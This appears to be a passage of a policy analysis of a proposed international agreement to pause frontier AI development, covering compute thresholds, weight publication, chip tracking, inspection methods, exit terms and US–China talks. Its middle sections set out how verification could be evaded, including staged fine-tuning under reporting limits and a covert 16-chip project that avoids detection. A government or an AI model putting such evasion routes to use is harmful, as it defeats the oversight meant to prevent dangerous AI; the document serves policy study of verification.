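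The draft's definitions do not make clear whether successive training runs on the same weights count together. If they don't, eleven groups could each train an open model with just under 10²² operations and publish the result for the next group to train further. No group would have to report anything, but the final version would have had more than 10²³ operations of further training. Drafters could close this gap by counting all training since the original release, though inspectors would struggle to reconstruct the history of a file that many groups had modified.

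The limits also leave out better instructions and tools, which can make a model more useful without changing its weights.

### Publishing methods and publishing weights

A limit on compute weakens as training methods improve. If the compute needed to train a model falls threefold each year, the rate used earlier, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ after five years, which is within the draft's limit for new models. The draft would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also ban work on better AI chips and on methods for training models across many scattered sites. States would have to stop people from publishing, teaching or funding such research.

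Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they exempt specific applications such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis. In the United States, a ban on publication would also raise a constitutional question that the courts have never settled. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

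No article of the draft forbids publishing weights. A company could obey every limit on training and still publish the weights of its strongest closed model the day after the agreement took effect. Outsiders would then have a model as capable as those at the frontier when the pause began.

The omission makes some sense given the draft's purpose. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, so they concentrated on preventing new ones. That reasoning is weaker for the models of late 2026, which write most of the code at one leading laboratory. Scher and colleagues do list working with China on standards for open weights as a preparatory step, but only for risks such as biological weapons.

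A release clause could require parties to stop anyone from publishing or handing over the weights of a model more capable than the best one already public. It would have to cover models trained before the agreement, since those would be the most capable models during a pause. It would also need to set a minimum security standard, because stolen weights can spread as widely as published ones.

### Models already in circulation

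Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, but think governments can prevent large modifications. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025 and released the weights of many of them.

The draft would indirectly restrict the use of the largest open models. It requires owners to keep any set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and Kimi K3's weights take up 1,400. Anyone who wanted to run K3 entirely on AI chips would therefore need a declared facility, unless they compressed the model further and accepted worse results. The memory limit is meant to prevent hidden training, and inspectors would not be looking for misuse, but a terrorist group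 would probably still avoid a facility open to inspection. The rule would not restrict models small enough to run on a laptop.

### States that join and states that stay out

The United States and China would run the agreement together, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon are all based in the two countries, so a release clause that bound only the United States and China would cover the leading publishers of open weights.

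Taiwan is a harder case. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would object to its signing as a state. The draft's solution is modeled on nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts under a separate arrangement although it is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Countries outside the agreement would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, while members could keep their chips under supervision. If a country or group anywhere seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Countries outside the agreement would have made no such promise, and the invasion of Iraq showed how badly a preventive war can go when the intelligence is wrong. Even an attack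 that destroyed the chips would leave any copies of a model stored on disks elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the agreement would give up some benefits of better AI, end the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors and hurt industry and financial markets. Tracking researchers and centralising chips would give authoritarian governments tools they could abuse. Scher and colleagues think the present course is more dangerous in this respect too, because a few people might end up controlling a superintelligence.

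### What inspectors can see

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could record new ones as they leave the factory, then use cameras and regular counts to check that the chips stay at the locations their owners declared.

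Inspectors would then have to establish what the chips were doing. In one method, the operator logs every job, and inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. Another method limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data with each other. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that only answer questions, so a group of 128 chips with a slow outside connection could serve customers but would contribute little to a large training run. Most of the technical methods still needed years of development when Scher and Thiergart wrote, though they think physical access to data centres could often compensate for the missing technology.

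All of this works best for large clusters. The table uses Scher and colleagues' estimates of how fast H100 chips can train and when authorities would have found clusters of each size. The times for 10²³ operations, the limit on further training, are a tenth of their times for 10²⁴ operations.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²³ operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Registered by | Main ways for other countries to find them |
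|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
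| 1 | 3 years | 32 years | Never | None |

A group with 100 chips could complete eight forbidden post-training runs before the authorities would expect to find it. The smallest clusters are a problem for longer, because the treaty text gives states 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 chips, but its appendix allows two years.

Small experiments are harder still to detect. Many of the useful ones need fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He lists 28 ways to verify compliance with a research ban and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. Governments could pay for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses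 that a legal ban would cut frontier research effort to 1 to 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

### A covert project that starts from a public model

Suppose a government that has signed the agreement secretly gives a dozen engineers 16 H100s, the most an owner may keep undeclared under the agreement. The chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The engineers download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That training would have taken ten years on their chips.

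After a week they pass 10²² operations and should have asked for permission. After 73 days they pass 10²³ and are breaking the ban on large modifications. The chips draw only about 11 kilowatts before cooling, so satellites wouldn't detect them. The most likely way to catch the project is through the chip seller or an engineer who talks about it.

The chips' 1,280 gigabytes of memory are enough to update every weight of a model with up to 80 billion parameters, at 16 bytes per parameter. For a model with 120 billion, the engineers would have to train a small set of extra weights instead. They could probably make it better at a particular military or hacking task. At the project's computing speed, an effort on the scale of DeepSeek's for R1 would take about four months, and one on the scale of Cursor's for Composer 2 would take 36 years, so the project would not threaten the frontier at first.

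It could become one in several ways. The government could set up ten such sites and link them over the internet, which the draft forbids but inspectors might not notice. Better methods could also make post-training three times as efficient each year, which would shrink the 36 years to 16 months after three years. Or somebody could publish a much stronger model for the engineers to start from, which is the only one of these possibilities that a release clause addresses directly.

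A stronger model might also replace the engineers. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification, especially once models can do most AI research themselves. A covert project would then need chips and the weights of a capable model, but hardly any experts. He therefore treats rules and norms on releasing weights as a second line of defence, after preventing the development of such models.

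### When the limits end

The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits under conditions that include a long record of researchers solving safety problems and strong controls on misuse and proliferation. A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters first.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that none of eight comparable international agreements sets out the conditions under which its purpose has been achieved and it can end. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. If the parties could not agree on the conditions for resuming, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

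Finke bases the notice period on construction times. The concern is that a country outside the agreement could get enough chips to rival the leaders, and the fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build. If an outsider is three months behind the paused level and moving at half its former pace, it will catch up in six months. A party that gave notice at the start of those six months could resume after four months under Finke's rule, but only after 12 under the draft's, even if it could keep its chips. But a short notice period also makes it easier for any party to leave on a pretext. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier. Published weights improve that chance and so strengthen the case for an easy exit.

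Weight release also affects whether the parties can safely raise the limits. A higher limit allows more capable models, and if developers can publish the weights, attackers will soon have those models without safeguards. Finke suggests that the parties could judge their controls on misuse partly by the number of incidents with existing models. One database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. But a low count for today's models is weak evidence about stronger ones, and someone who wanted to prolong the pause could stage incidents.

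The parties could instead require a model to withstand paid testers. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected system, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. Even a better result would apply only to closed models. It would make sense to raise the limit first for models whose weights stay private, and to require separate evidence before anyone publishes a model's weights.

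### The nuclear comparison

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. Almost every country has joined, and the agency monitors over 700 facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Scher and colleagues propose a similar bargain for AI, in which members could use AI chips and existing models in return for accepting limits and inspections.

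The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a mixed record. India and Pakistan never signed it, and both have tested nuclear weapons. Israel never signed either and almost certainly has them. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended the withdrawal, and left in 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions have not made it give up its weapons. Still, the treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states well below what it would have been. Scher and colleagues want stricter terms for AI because they think a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. If the main worry is instead misuse of weaker models, slowing most countries for decades would be a very good result.

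Chips fit the nuclear comparison fairly well, since they are scarce, expensive and hard to make in secret, but weights do not. Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by weighing what is left, but they have no similar check for weights because a developer that gives away a model still has it. Nuclear designs are a closer parallel. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge plans and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and the plans were easy to copy. But buyers still needed years to produce enough material for a bomb, whereas someone who downloads a model can run it the same day on rented chips.

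Free weights also weaken the incentive to join. A country outside the nuclear treaty has trouble buying reactors and fuel, but one that stayed out of an AI agreement could keep using Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The members could offer it better chips and perhaps access to stronger closed models, though that offer would be worth less if somebody published the weights of those models too.

### How far governments have got

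On 25 September 2026, at the end of a state visit by Xi Jinping, the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November. InfoCom (2026) notes in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share.

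Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. The experts VOA interviewed expect a system of notifications, not joint rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can manage for now.

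US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as established by 11 November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and said they were setting up the incident channel. His remarks don't establish that officials had held the exchange due by November, and comparing test methods falls well short of agreeing on a limit.

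Bessent said before the summit that Washington and Beijing had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Neither that account nor his reported remarks in November mention open weights. Testing before release would be a natural way to raise the subject, because a bad test result is most useful before a developer publishes weights, which it can't undo.

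### A narrower agreement on releases

The United States and China could agree to restrict what their companies publish without restricting training. Each would promise that no developer on its territory would release the weights of a model that gave more than an agreed amount of help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Evaluators would test a version of each model that had been made deliberately dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Both governments have a reason to want this, since China's Commerce Ministry also cited non-state attackers when it drafted its export controls.

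Such an agreement would be much easier to verify than a pause, because nobody can publish a model in secret. Either government could download a released model and test it within days, without sending inspectors into the other's data centres. But nobody could recall the weights by then, so the agreement would depend on tests before release and on penalties that companies feared. A government could also let somebody leak a model anonymously and deny responsibility. The two sides would have to agree on the tests, and a good test of biological skills may itself contain information that neither wants to share.

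China would give up more than the United States by agreeing to limit weight releases, because Chinese laboratories publish the strongest open models, and it might ask for chips in return. American companies that sell closed models would face less competition. A laboratory in a third country might eventually publish models like those the two countries had withheld, though it would need enough chips to build them.

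A release agreement's biggest weakness is that it would not slow frontier AI development. Companies could continue to train stronger models and use them to automate their own research, the danger that most worries advocates of a pause. The Institute for Progress proposes a middle option in which governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. A company that crossed the threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or to new uses of existing models. The institute wants the US–China dialogue to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them, and it wants the United States to build a data centre whose work outsiders can fully check.

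An agreement on weight release would probably do more to keep dangerous skills from terrorists and small groups than a pause without a release clause, and it would require far smaller sacrifices. It would do much less against a hostile state that can steal or build its own models, and almost nothing to prevent loss of control of a closed model. The two governments should still negotiate it first, because a later pause can't recall weights that developers publish in the meantime.
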